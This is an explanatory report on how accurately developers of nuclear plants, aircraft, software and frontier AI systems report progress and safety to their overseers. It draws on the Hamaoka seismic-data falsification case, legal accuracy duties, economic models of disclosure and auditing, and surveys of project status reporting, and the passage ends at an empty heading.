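# How accurately developers of high-hazard systems report progress and safety to their overseers

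## What developers report, to whom, and what makes a report inaccurate

Companies that build nuclear plants, aircraft, weapons and, more recently, the most capable AI systems know far more about their own work than the public bodies that oversee them. Those bodies rely on the companies to tell them how far the work has come, which hazards remain, and whether the system is safe enough to run. Economists, accountants, engineers and accident investigators have studied how accurate these reports are and how their accuracy changes when the overseer cannot check them.

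In a recent Japanese case, Chubu Electric, the country's third-largest utility, needed approval from the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the nuclear safety regulator, to restart reactors 3 and 4 at its Hamaoka plant. Both had been idle since the Fukushima disaster of 2011. As part of its review, the NRA had to settle the "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking that the plant must withstand. Future earthquakes can't be measured, so the company calculates simulated seismic waves and the regulator reviews the result. According to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026), Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of waves under different calculation conditions and chosen the one closest to the average as its "representative wave". According to ARY News' *Japan nuclear plant operator may have underestimated quake risks*, the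 NRA accepted the resulting estimate of 1,200 gal (a unit of acceleration) in September 2023. This was more than nine years after Chubu applied for approval of reactor 4.

Chubu's employees had actually chosen the wave they wanted first, then picked the other 19 so that their chosen wave was closest to the average. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the company had asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 candidates, and in some cases from nearly 30,000. A reviewer who recomputed the average of the 20 submitted waves would have confirmed that the representative wave was closest to it, because the false part of Chubu's report was its account of how it selected the 20.

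The NRA found out from a whistleblower in February 2025. Chubu had also tried to hide the selection, partly by overwriting data, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Withdraws N-Reactor Restart Screening Applications*. A committee of outside lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208. It could not judge the other 17 for lack of records, according to *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (张, 2026). The same dispatch, citing Japanese media and their unnamed sources, reports that the regulator's staff placed the case at the most serious of four levels.

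### Progress reports and safety cases

A *progress report* is a developer's statement to an overseer of what it has completed, what remains and when it will finish. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts:

- objectives, which fix what "safe enough" means (their illustration for an AI system treats as unacceptable a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths);
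- arguments that the system meets the objectives;
- evidence for the arguments, such as test results;
- scope, the conditions under which all this holds.

The reader is supposed to assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Usually the developer writes the case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a regulator or the company's board acts on it. Sometimes the regulator both reviews and decides.

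Safety cases spread after a run of industrial accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, regulators had mostly enforced fixed design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining its own system as a whole. Safety cases draw on the developer's expertise, but they also make oversight depend more on the developer's own account. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics of safety cases warn of false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

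Progress reports and safety cases overlap a good deal. A safety case has to show how the developer assessed and achieved safety, so it also reports which analyses are finished and which hazards are still open. The contractor for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft presented its work on the safety case as done while hazards in it were still open. A progress report that marks "seismic analysis complete" also makes a claim about safety.

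Schedule pressure can therefore distort safety evidence, and it seems to have done so at Hamaoka. The committee concluded that some departments had felt pressure from senior management over delays to the restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reports that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team working on the permit.

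### Who receives the reports

An *overseer* is any outside body that receives the reports. The research covers three kinds. A safety regulator, such as the NRA, has legal power over whether and how a company may build or operate a hazardous system. An economic regulator controls prices or revenues, typically of a monopoly such as an electricity network or water company, and needs to know what the work costs. A government customer, such as a defence ministry buying a fighter aircraft, pays for the system and wants to know whether it will arrive on time and work.

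Much of the best evidence on reporting comes from economic regulators and government customers, because costs and delivery dates leave records that researchers can later compare with the original claims. These findings need care when applied to safety, because the incentives differ. A company whose permitted prices rise with its reported costs gains by making those costs look high, while one that wants an operating licence gains by making hazards look small. Government customers may also welcome good news, because officials who have championed a programme seldom want it cancelled. A safety regulator's budget, at least in principle, does not depend on whether the reactor goes ahead.

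### Four kinds of inaccuracy

Reports go wrong in ways that differ in what the writer knew and did:

- *Honest error*: the writer believes a statement that is wrong. An engineer misreads a calibration table and reports a test pressure that the valve never reached.
- *Optimistic bias*: the writer reports a better state than the one they believe to be true. A programme manager who privately expects delivery in March writes "December".
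- *Selective omission*: every stated fact is true, but the missing facts would change the reader's conclusion. A company lists nine tests that its system passed and leaves out the tenth, which it failed.
- *Falsification*: the writer states as fact something they know to be untrue, or alters the records behind it. Chubu described a method of choosing waves that it had not used.

Psychologists use the similar phrase "optimism bias" for sincere overconfidence. Under the definitions here, a manager who expects to finish in December and is wrong has made an honest error. An outsider who sees only the promised and actual dates cannot tell this manager from one who never believed the promised date. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the writer believed at the time, such as an internal email, a private estimate, or an experiment in which the researcher fixed the true state in advance.

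A single sentence can turn an omission into a falsification. If Chubu had submitted its 20 waves without saying how it chose them, the charge would have been omission. Optimistic bias occurs mostly in estimates, such as a finishing date or a percentage complete. It is the hardest of the four to prove because no record exists that could contradict the estimate.

### Information asymmetry and independent checking

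*Information asymmetry* means that the developer knows things about the system that the overseer does not know and cannot easily find out. At Hamaoka, the overseer lacked knowledge of the pool of candidate waves. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, suggested in The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) that oversight inside the utility may also have been lacking, because ground-motion data require such specialised expertise. Several people handle a report before it reaches a regulator, and any of them can make it inaccurate. Knowledge was uneven within Chubu as well. According to World Nuclear News, whistleblowers raised concerns in 2019 and 2021, and senior management dismissed them.

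How easily an overseer can find things out depends partly on its staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been losing experienced people, and one of its commissioners, Bradley Crowell, told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that interns and fellows would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The rule lets applicants reuse test data from reactor programmes run by the Departments of Energy and Defense. Opponents pointed out that some of the data might carry classified restrictions, and the NRC answered that it would still review every application independently. Even if the NRC meets that commitment legally, independent review may become harder in practice as its senior reviewers leave.

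*Independent checking* is verification by someone whose pay, access and conclusions the developer does not control. Few arrangements fully meet all three conditions, so independence is best treated as a matter of degree. The weakest arrangement is self-report, where the overseer has only the developer's own account. Review by a colleague adds a second reader, but that reader has the same employer and often the same deadline.

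The next level up is an auditor whom the developer pays. A *third-party auditor* is an outside firm or institute that verifies a developer's claims against evidence, regardless of who hires it. In *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors*, Le Coze and Journé report that consulting firms write most of the safety cases for hazardous industrial plants in France. A government inspector who doubts a safety case can demand a third-party review, but the operating company selects and contracts the reviewer, often another consulting firm.

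An auditor paid by someone other than the developer, such as a public fund, has less reason to please the developer, but the developer may still decide which files the auditor sees. The regulator can avoid that problem by inspecting the files itself, if the law gives inspectors a right of entry and the agency has people who understand what they find. Reading a submission closely is a weaker check than inspecting the files behind it, as the years of review at Hamaoka showed.

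However, who pays an auditor does not fully determine what the auditor reports. Chubu itself set up the committee that found fault with 208 of its assessments, though the NRA was already investigating by then. A *back-check*, a second measurement made without the first auditor, is a direct way to test whether that auditor reported truthfully.

### The legal duty of accuracy

The law usually backs up this checking with a duty to be accurate. In the United States, for example, NRC's *§ 50.9 Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987), usually cited as 10 CFR 50.9, requires the information that a nuclear applicant or licensee gives the Commission to be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The same standard applies to records that the company must keep. eCFR's *§ 30.9 Completeness and accuracy of information*, a parallel rule for licences to hold radioactive materials, has the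 same wording.

Another paragraph of 50.9 requires a company to notify the NRC within two working days of identifying information with a significant implication for public health and safety. The company breaches this paragraph only if it has itself identified the information as significant, so a company that never looks for such information, or never writes down that a finding is serious, may not breach it.

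The general criminal provision, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, covers false statements to any branch of the federal government and carries up to five years in prison (eight where terrorism is involved). According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *908. Elements of 18 U.S.C. § 1001*, prosecutors have to establish that the statement or act was material, that it fell within federal jurisdiction, and that the person acted knowingly and willfully.

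The two provisions cover the four kinds of inaccuracy differently. The accuracy duty in 50.9 has no test of intent, so as worded it makes even an honest error a violation if the error is material. It also requires information to be "complete", which covers selective omission. Section 1001 does not cover honest error, and it covers concealment only where someone used a "trick, scheme, or device". Both provisions cover falsification. Optimistic bias is hard to pursue under either, because a prosecutor would have to show that a forecast differed from what its writer privately believed.

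The NRC can respond to breaches of its rules by issuing notices of violation, imposing civil penalties, demanding information, and modifying, suspending or revoking a licence. The rules may change. Power Magazine reports that in July 2026 the agency proposed 17 reforms across eight parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains the accuracy duty.

### Frontier AI developers and the available evidence

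*Frontier AI developers*, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They describe safety in three main documents. A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A *system card* gives the test results and safeguards for a particular model. A *risk report* periodically assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including those it uses only internally. None of these is automatically a safety case. As Buhl and colleagues point out, a company that shows it has followed its framework must still explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. These developers also work under different laws from Chubu. Some recent AI laws impose reporting duties, but an American developer needs no licence to release a model, and section 1001 applies less clearly to a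 document on a company's website than to a statement made to a federal agency.

No single kind of evidence is enough to establish how accurate reports are. Economic theory can predict when a self-interested developer would tell the truth and how an overseer could encourage it, but it does not measure how often developers actually do so. Surveys of project staff depend on their candour about how they report. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, because the experimenter knows the true state of the imaginary project, but the stakes are small. Field studies that compare reports with independent measurements come closest to a direct answer, because they measure the gap between the two in real businesses. Programme records cover far larger projects over many years, but a missed date may reflect bias, error or bad luck.

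Official investigations can use emails and witnesses to establish who knew what. But they usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they cannot show how often reports are inaccurate. Hamaoka's two reactors were among 17 at various stages of restart review in Japan, and the findings against Chubu do not show how accurate the other submissions are. Outside reviewers of AI developers' documents can see which tests a system card describes and which it leaves out, but they usually need access to the model or the company's records to tell whether the results are true.

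## What economic theory predicts about self-reported information

Economists have modelled how much an overseer can learn from a developer who wants it to believe something better than the truth. The answer depends mostly on what the overseer can check. It can check a test result if the developer hands over the test log, but it has to wait until December to check a promise to finish by then. In many other cases it may learn the truth later, perhaps from a whistleblower, and can then impose a penalty. Economists model each of these situations separately, but in every model they look for an *equilibrium*, meaning a way of reporting and a way of reading reports such that neither side would gain by changing only its own.

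### Reports that the overseer cannot check

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender who sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it, which is why economists call it "cheap talk".

In the textbook version, the true state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here it can represent how safe a system is, with 1 the safest. Only the developer knows this number. The overseer decides how freely the system may operate, also on a scale from 0 to 1, and wants its decision to match the true state. The developer wants the decision to exceed the true state by a fixed amount, *b*, called its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual decision and the one it wanted.

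Exact reports can't be credible in this setting. Suppose the true state is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1. If the overseer believed every number it received, the developer would report 0.6. An overseer who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the developer would add 0.2, and so on without end.

Vaguer reports can remain credible. If the developer says only "low" or "high", with the boundary at some point *t*, the overseer chooses the middle of the reported range, which is t/2 after "low" and (1 + t)/2 after "high". A developer whose true state is exactly *t* must find the two decisions equally good, so the decision it wants, t + b, must be halfway between them. Solving for the boundary gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

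With b = 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3 and the overseer's two decisions are 0.15 and 0.65. A developer whose true state is 0.29 would like a decision of 0.39. That is slightly closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the developer truthfully says "low". It would like to exaggerate a little, but saying "high" would move the overseer's decision too far.

Reports with more levels work in the same way, and each range has to be 4b wider than the one below it. With N levels, the lowest range has a width of (1 − 2bN(N − 1))/N, as set out in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models. This width has to be above zero, so a report can distinguish N levels only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. According to *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), two levels therefore require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12 and four a bias below 1/24.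 The formula gives these results for some sample values:

| Bias *b* | Most levels a report can distinguish | Width of each range, from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 7 | from 0.02 up to 0.26 |

At b = 0.25 the "low" range shrinks to nothing. Every developer would then say "high", and the overseer learns nothing from hearing it.

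Even a crude report can be useful. With no report, the overseer's average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The two-level report at b = 0.1 cuts this to about 0.031, a reduction of 63%. Bad news is also more precise than good news, because "low" narrows the state to a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for "high".

In this model, the overseer knows the developer's bias and allows for it, so the developer doesn't fool it on average. But the overseer gets less detailed information. The missing detail hurts the developer too, because the overseer's errors move the decision away from what the developer wanted as well as from the truth. The developer would be better off if it could commit to reporting exactly, so even a biased developer has a reason to accept independent checking.

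These figures are upper limits because there is always an equilibrium in which the overseer ignores every report, however small the bias. The original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a corrigendum, but the theorem holds.

It is harder to tell whether a real developer's bias is small. A nuclear operator would suffer badly from a meltdown, so it shares some of the regulator's interest in keeping a dangerous reactor from operating. But a company that will go bankrupt without a licence may want approval whether or not its reactor is safe. If so, the regulator learns nothing from its unsupported assurances.

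### Evidence that the overseer can check

The prediction is very different if the developer can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, by the economist Navin Kartik, traces this approach to two papers from 1981.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller may say nothing or say "at least six", but may not lie. If the box held seven apples, the seller would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so a buyer who hears "at least six" concludes that it holds exactly six. A buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Since buyers always assume the worst that fits the statement, the seller does best by disclosing the exact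 number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games. One of his examples is a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator. In his model, a seller has several pieces of data and may describe them as vaguely as it likes, as long as the description is true.

A seller can always disclose everything, so it will never choose a report that leaves a worse impression than full disclosure would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never lower than the full data would support. A rational buyer's estimates must also be right on average, so if they are never too low, they can't be too high either. The buyer therefore ends up with the same estimate as if it had seen all the data, whatever the seller reports.

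Applied to safety, this argument would mean that if an overseer treats every gap in a report as bad news, developers will soon stop leaving gaps. But this holds only if the overseer can easily verify each statement and knows what evidence could exist. Grossman acknowledged in a footnote that a house has so many possible defects that a buyer may not know what to ask. The overseer of a new technology is often in a similar position.

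Milgrom also considered a seller with N results and a buyer that has time for only k of them. In one equilibrium, the seller reports its k best results, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer still isn't fooled, although it knows less than it would with all the data.

That protection depends on the overseer knowing N. Suppose each test score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A developer who runs one test and reports the score will average 0.5. A developer who runs nine tests and reports only the best score will average 0.9, even if its system is no better. An overseer can correct for this if it knows there were nine tests, but not if it believes there was only one. Milgrom suggested studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the seller has, but left it open. Chubu Electric's regulator was in that buyer's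 position because it didn't know how many candidate earthquake waves the company had discarded.

Company managers are often reluctant to disclose information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price without changing the company's future earnings. By Grossman's argument, they should disclose it. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) attributes their reluctance to investors not knowing whether a manager has a forecast. Investors therefore can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, which lets managers with bad news withhold it.

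An invented example shows how much developers can hide. Suppose that three in four developers have run a safety test, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the overseer can't tell which ones. In equilibrium, developers with scores above 1/3 publish them and the rest stay silent. Half of the silent developers have no score, and the overseer's best estimate for them is the average of all scores, 1/2. The other half are hiding scores that average 1/6. The overseer therefore estimates a silent developer's score at 1/3, the average of 1/2 and 1/6, so a developer that scored 0.2 looks better if it stays silent.

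More generally, the cut-off is s/(1 + s), where *s* is the square root of the share of developers without a test. If 99% have run the test, the cut-off falls to 1/11, and if all have run it, the cut-off is zero and Grossman's result holds again. Requiring developers to run a test can therefore lead them to publish bad results even if publication stays voluntary, as long as the overseer knows they ran it.

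Grossman doubted the value of laws that require disclosure. He argued that if disclosing costs nothing, sellers will do it anyway, and a broad legal duty may lead them to give buyers too much irrelevant material for fear of lawsuits. He urged extreme caution about this conclusion where disclosure is costly. Dye gives another reason for caution by explaining why some sellers stay silent even when disclosure is free. A legal duty of completeness, like the NRC's, at least makes that silence unlawful.

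Grossman proposed that sellers offer warranties when buyers can't verify quality. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but can easily tell when it breaks down. A seller who refuses to offer full compensation for a breakdown reveals that it expects one. This works less well for catastrophic hazards, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer's promise to compensate disaster victims therefore reveals little if the claims would bankrupt it.

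### Penalties for hiding bad news

Most safety reporting falls between these cases. The overseer can't verify everything immediately, but it sometimes learns the truth later and can punish what it finds. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) examines when people who have broken a rule will report themselves.

Suppose a violator faces a 30% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty if caught, so staying silent costs it $3 million on average. If the authority charges slightly less than $3 million to anyone who comes forward, violators will report themselves. Deterrence barely changes, because breaking the rule costs almost as much as before. The authority saves the money it would have spent finding those who report, and violators who dislike risk prefer a certain payment to a gamble. The authority must still investigate those who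 stay silent, because violators will stop reporting if the chance of detection falls.

Admitting a safety problem may also cost a developer money by delaying the project. An invented example extends Kaplow and Shavell's logic to this case. Let D be the cost of the delay, p the chance that the overseer discovers a concealed problem, and F the penalty if it does. Assume that the overseer imposes no penalty for an honest report. Reporting the problem then costs D, while concealing it costs pF on average, so a developer that minimises its expected cost will report the problem only if D is at most pF.

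Suppose candid reporting would cause a delay that costs the developer $20 million. A $1 million penalty, the maximum for a violation under California's frontier AI law, would not be enough to deter concealment even if detection were certain. A $100 million penalty would be enough if the chance of detection were at least 0.2.

This assumes that a developer who is caught pays the penalty and nothing else. Discovery may also bring the delay that the developer was trying to avoid. Candour then pays if D is at most p(F + D), and small penalties look less hopeless:

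| Penalty | Chance of detection needed if discovery brings only the penalty | Chance needed if discovery also brings the $20 million delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | never enough | 95% |
| $20 million | 100% | 50% |
| $100 million | 20% | 17% |
| $400 million | 5% | 5% |

Chubu's case looks more like the right-hand column, because the company withdrew its restart applications. Other developers may be closer to the middle column. A company caught years later may already have earned the revenue that an honest report would have postponed, and the managers who chose silence may have left.

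Whether penalties deter misreporting depends on how likely the developer thinks it is that the overseer will both discover a misreport and prove it. For an optimistic forecast, that likelihood is close to zero, so penalties do little and the overseer is left with what economists call cheap talk, statements that have no direct consequences for the developer whether or not they are true.

An overseer can also encourage developers to report bad news by making it less disruptive to do so, for example by letting unaffected work continue while they fix the problem. But sometimes a delay is necessary to keep the public safe.

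### Auditors whom the developer pays

An auditor can be hired to check claims that the overseer cannot verify, but the overseer must then rely on the auditor's report, and the auditor's incentives depend on who hires it.

If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor's future income depends on keeping the developer satisfied. Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $100,000 a year from a client it expects to keep for another eight years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that client by 50 percentage points, it would cost the firm an average of $400,000 in lost profit. If a lenient report has a 2% chance of being exposed, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $20 million for the harsh report to be more profitable. The auditor can be lenient without taking a bribe or stating anything false, for example by accepting a doubtful explanation or leaving a suspicious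 file unopened.

Letting a developer choose its auditor makes audits less reliable, even if every auditor is honest. Auditors differ in strictness, and a developer who can shop around will tend to hire a lenient one. This is much like running nine tests and reporting only the best result. An overseer who sees only the chosen auditor's report doesn't know which others the developer considered.

A counterargument follows the same logic as Grossman's apples. A developer with a safe system should want the strictest auditor available, because a pass from that auditor is worth more. Choosing a lenient auditor would then reveal that a developer's system is less safe. But this works only if the overseer can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which is hard when auditors' errors are rarely discovered.

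The theory suggests separate remedies for these problems. Assigning auditors at random stops developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a central fund means a harsh report no longer costs them income, as long as the developer can't have them replaced. Back-checks make it more likely that someone will catch a lenient report. Researchers tried these remedies together in an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

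### What the models leave out

Grossman assumed that seller and buyer would never deal with each other again, because that gives the seller the strongest reason to mislead. Most developers, however, deal with the same regulator for decades. If a developer is caught misreporting once, the regulator may question all its later reports, so a developer with a good reputation has more to lose. But this deterrent also depends on detection. Chubu's reputation did not suffer for its earthquake data until a whistleblower came forward. Developers also want a reputation for finishing on time, which may make their reports more optimistic.

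Many engineers dislike lying, whether or not they would be punished for it. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender whose dislike of lying grows with the size of the lie. Senders still exaggerate and readers discount what they hear, but reports are more informative than cheap talk. Near the top of the scale, senders with different information make the same highest claim, so readers can't tell them apart. Reports of percentage complete may have this problem, since nobody can claim more than 100%.

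*Truth and Deception* (2026) distinguishes a dislike of misleading people from a dislike of stating falsehoods. A sender with only the first dislike behaves like Crawford and Sobel's biased sender, and full honesty is again impossible. If the sender also slightly dislikes stating falsehoods, the model has an equilibrium in which reports convey everything the sender knows. Claims don't bunch at the top as they do in Kartik's model, perhaps because the sender's information has no upper limit. Both papers suggest that professional ethics can improve reports a good deal without making each one literally true.

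All of these models treat the developer as a single person who is honest with themselves. In a real company, bad news may have different consequences for the engineer who sees the problem, the manager who writes the report and the executive who signs it. Any of them may also be deceiving themselves. A manager who has convinced himself that the system is safe sees no risk of being punished for concealment, so a larger penalty won't change what he writes.

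A developer may not know the truth because it chose not to find out. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei 2015) changes Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender has to acquire its information, usually at a cost, before it reports. The sender has no reason to acquire details that it would not pass on. A developer might therefore report everything it knows and still tell the overseer little, because it never ran the tests that could have produced bad news. Penalties that depend on what the company knew, as under the NRC's two-day notification rule, can further discourage it from running those tests.

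## Surveys and laboratory studies of how project managers report status

In the late 1990s, information systems researchers began studying how project managers report bad news, partly to explain why failing software projects so often surprise executives. One such project was CONFIRM, a $125 million reservation system for hotels and car-rental firms. When it failed, senior managers blamed employees for not disclosing its true status, as Keil, Smith and colleagues recount in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014).

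Keil and colleagues counted about fifteen studies of misreporting on information technology (IT) projects, most of them by an overlapping group of authors. In nearly all of them, the manager reports to an executive in the same organisation. The evidence is mostly what managers say about their own behaviour, or what volunteers say they would do in an imaginary project. It can suggest why managers misreport, but it can't establish how often a nuclear or aircraft company misleads its regulator.

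### How often managers bias their reports

In *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007), Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated from a sample of 56 experienced software project managers that managers slant their reports 60% of the time, and that they do so optimistically at least twice as often as pessimistically. If the ratio were exactly two to one, 40% of reports would make the project look better than the manager believed, 20% would make it look worse and 40% would reflect what the manager believed.

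Later accounts of this study differ on the source of the 60% figure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a review of 14 studies by four of the researchers involved in them, describes it as a finding from the managers' records. In Keil and colleagues, the same four researchers write that the work grew out of a simulation model based on the opinions of a few risk experts and the sample of 56 managers, and that the figure applies to high-risk projects. It is therefore best read as an informed estimate for difficult projects. The figure also doesn't show how large the slant was, which matters because moving a finishing date by a week does less harm than hiding a failed test.

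The review suggests that employees report optimistically partly because they want senior managers to think them competent, and that those who expect blame for a problem tend to postpone the news in the hope of fixing it before anyone finds out. An auditor whom Keil and colleagues interviewed described a manager leaving a problem for next month's report because he thinks he can overcome it this month.

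### Misjudging a project and misdescribing it

Snow and Keil (2002), in *The challenge of accurate software project status reporting*, modeled status reporting in two stages. The manager first forms a view of the project, which may be mistaken, and then reports that view, perhaps with a slant. *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* (2015) calls the mistake "error", the slant "bias" and their combined effect "distortion".

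An invented example shows how the stages combine. Suppose 300 of 1,000 projects are in trouble. Managers judge their project's status correctly 90% of the time, and when they see trouble, they report the project as "fine" 40% of the time.

- Of the 300 troubled projects, managers recognise 270 and mistake 30 for healthy ones. They then report 108 of the 270 as fine, so 138 troubled projects get a "fine" report.
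- Of the 700 healthy projects, managers judge 630 correctly and believe that 70 are in trouble. They report 28 of those 70 as fine, so 658 healthy projects get a "fine" report.

The overseer receives 796 "fine" reports, and 138 of them, or 17%, hide trouble. It hears about only 162 of the 300 troubled projects.

If managers reported exactly what they believed, 30 out of 660 "fine" reports would hide trouble, or just under 5%. If they instead judged every project perfectly but still concealed 40% of the trouble, 120 out of 820 would, or about 15%. With these numbers, candour helps much more than better judgement. The model in *A Framework for Assessing the Reliability of Software Project Status Reports* is consistent with this, since the amount of bias heavily influenced the gap between true and reported status. Better judgement could matter more for a new technology that even its developers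 understand poorly, because they would make more honest errors.

Now suppose the overseer asks a second person about each project that the manager called fine. The value of a second "fine" depends on where that person's opinion comes from:

| Second observer | Share of projects called "fine" by both that are in trouble |
|---|---|
| Repeats the manager's report | 17% |
| Forms a separate view, but hides trouble as often as the manager does | 9% |
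| Relies on the manager's private view, but reports it candidly | 5% |
| Forms a separate view and reports it candidly | 2% |

These figures assume that an observer with a separate view is also right 90% of the time and makes mistakes unrelated to the manager's. If candid, that observer would wrongly clear only about 14 of the 138 hidden cases. A reviewer who works mainly from the manager's documents will share some of the manager's mistakes, so even a candid reviewer's results probably fall between the last two rows.

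MIT Sloan Management Review advises executives to ask people at several levels of a project about its status and to trust a report more if they all corroborate it. This is sensible if those people have seen the work for themselves, but their agreement adds very little if they all learned the status from the same manager.

The review also argues that pessimists write the most accurate reports, because their pessimism offsets their errors. This could work for a finishing date. A manager who expects to finish in March, when June is realistic, gets closer to the truth by reporting May. It works less well when managers can report only "fine" or "in trouble". Suppose the managers in the example reported "in trouble" for every project they believed was in trouble, and for a random 20% of those they believed healthy. Just under 5% of their "fine" reports would be wrong, the same share as for candid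 managers, and the overseer would have to deal with 126 extra false alarms.

### The executive who receives the report

Iacovou, Smith and Thompson (2005), in *The Linkage Between Reporting Quality and Performance in Information Systems Projects*, surveyed people who write status reports and, separately, people who receive them. Both groups associated better reporting with better project results. A survey like this can't show whether accurate reports improve projects or whether managers find it easier to report accurately when there is little bad news.

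The same three researchers later surveyed 561 project managers about their reporting to executives. Optimistic bias made reports worse, according to Keil and colleagues, and three things about the executive affected how much of it there was:

- *Power.* Managers biased their reports more when the executive had more influence over their future careers.
- *Trust.* Managers who trusted the executive less misreported more.
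- *Communication.* Managers were more truthful when they thought the executive gave them good information and was candid with them.

The executive's familiarity with software development and whether the executive and manager belonged to the same organisation had only indirect effects. These two factors are the survey's closest match to the position of an outside regulator, who often knows less than the developer and always belongs to a different organisation. But the executives were not regulators, and the managers were describing their own conduct, so a manager who had slanted his reports might prefer to remember the executive as untrustworthy.

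The finding on power is a problem for overseers because a regulator needs the power to stop a project, but that power also makes it risky for people to report bad news.

In *Biased project status reports*, Thompson, Iacovou and Smith (2009) surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on new computer systems in government agencies. Respondents were more likely to bias their reports when a project was large or important, or had few controls. Reactor and fighter aircraft projects are large and important, but they usually have far more controls than office computer projects.

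Workplace culture also seems to affect misreporting. In a survey of about 250 people on state government projects, those who described their organisation as strict about following rules misreported less, and those who described a culture of self-interest misreported more. People who were willing to take risks or had high career ambitions were also more likely to misreport. These traits may be common among people who choose to lead difficult projects, though the survey didn't test this.

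### Experiments with imaginary projects

In a survey, a project's size, its controls and its manager's character all vary together, but an experiment can separate their effects. Researchers typically give participants a description of a troubled software project, with one or two details changed between groups, and ask whether they would report the bad news.

Tan, Smith, Keil and Montealegre (2003) tested how reporting is affected by information asymmetry and by organisational climate, meaning how well the organisation receives bad news. MIT Sloan Management Review describes a comparison of 162 working professionals in the United States with 192 in Singapore, all taking evening classes for a master's degree. The Americans responded more strongly to the work climate and to promised rewards for accurate reporting. Keil and colleagues list both climate and information asymmetry among the factors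 that experiments have shown to affect willingness to report. The finding on information asymmetry supports the basic assumption of the economic models, that people report differently when the other side can't easily find out. The experiments don't show how much reporting would improve if an overseer had better access to information, because participants had no job or bonus at stake.

Other experiments varied the consequences of not reporting. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) changed how much damage the project's failure would do and asked about reporting inside and outside the organisation. *The Effect of IT Failure Impact and Personal Morality* (Park, Keil and Kim, 2009) used a three-step model of whistleblowing, in which people judge whether someone ought to report the problem, then whether the duty falls on them, and then whether they are willing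 to do it. The expected impact of failure directly affected only the first judgement, and influenced willingness through it. Personal morality affected all three steps. An engineer may therefore agree that a hazard is serious and that the regulator should know, and still leave the reporting to someone else.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review, Park, Im and Keil (2008) found that people were less likely to report a problem if they thought it was their own fault and if they believed there was still enough time to fix it. Keil, Im and Mähring (2007), in *Reporting bad news on software projects*, gave some participants the chance to blame an outside supplier. This made Americans more willing to report the bad news but had no significant effect on South Koreans. An overseer might therefore hear about a supplier's mistakes sooner than about the developer's own.

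Even when managers report candidly, executives sometimes ignore them. Many auditors told researchers that executives had played down or disregarded their warnings about troubled projects. MIT Sloan Management Review also recounts the launch of HealthCare.gov, the US government's $630 million health-insurance website, in October 2013. A consulting firm had warned of many of the site's problems in late March, and some senior White House officials were briefed on the warning in April. Yet some members of Congress, which oversees the executive branch, said that as late as September they had heard the project was on track.

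### When auditing makes managers more evasive

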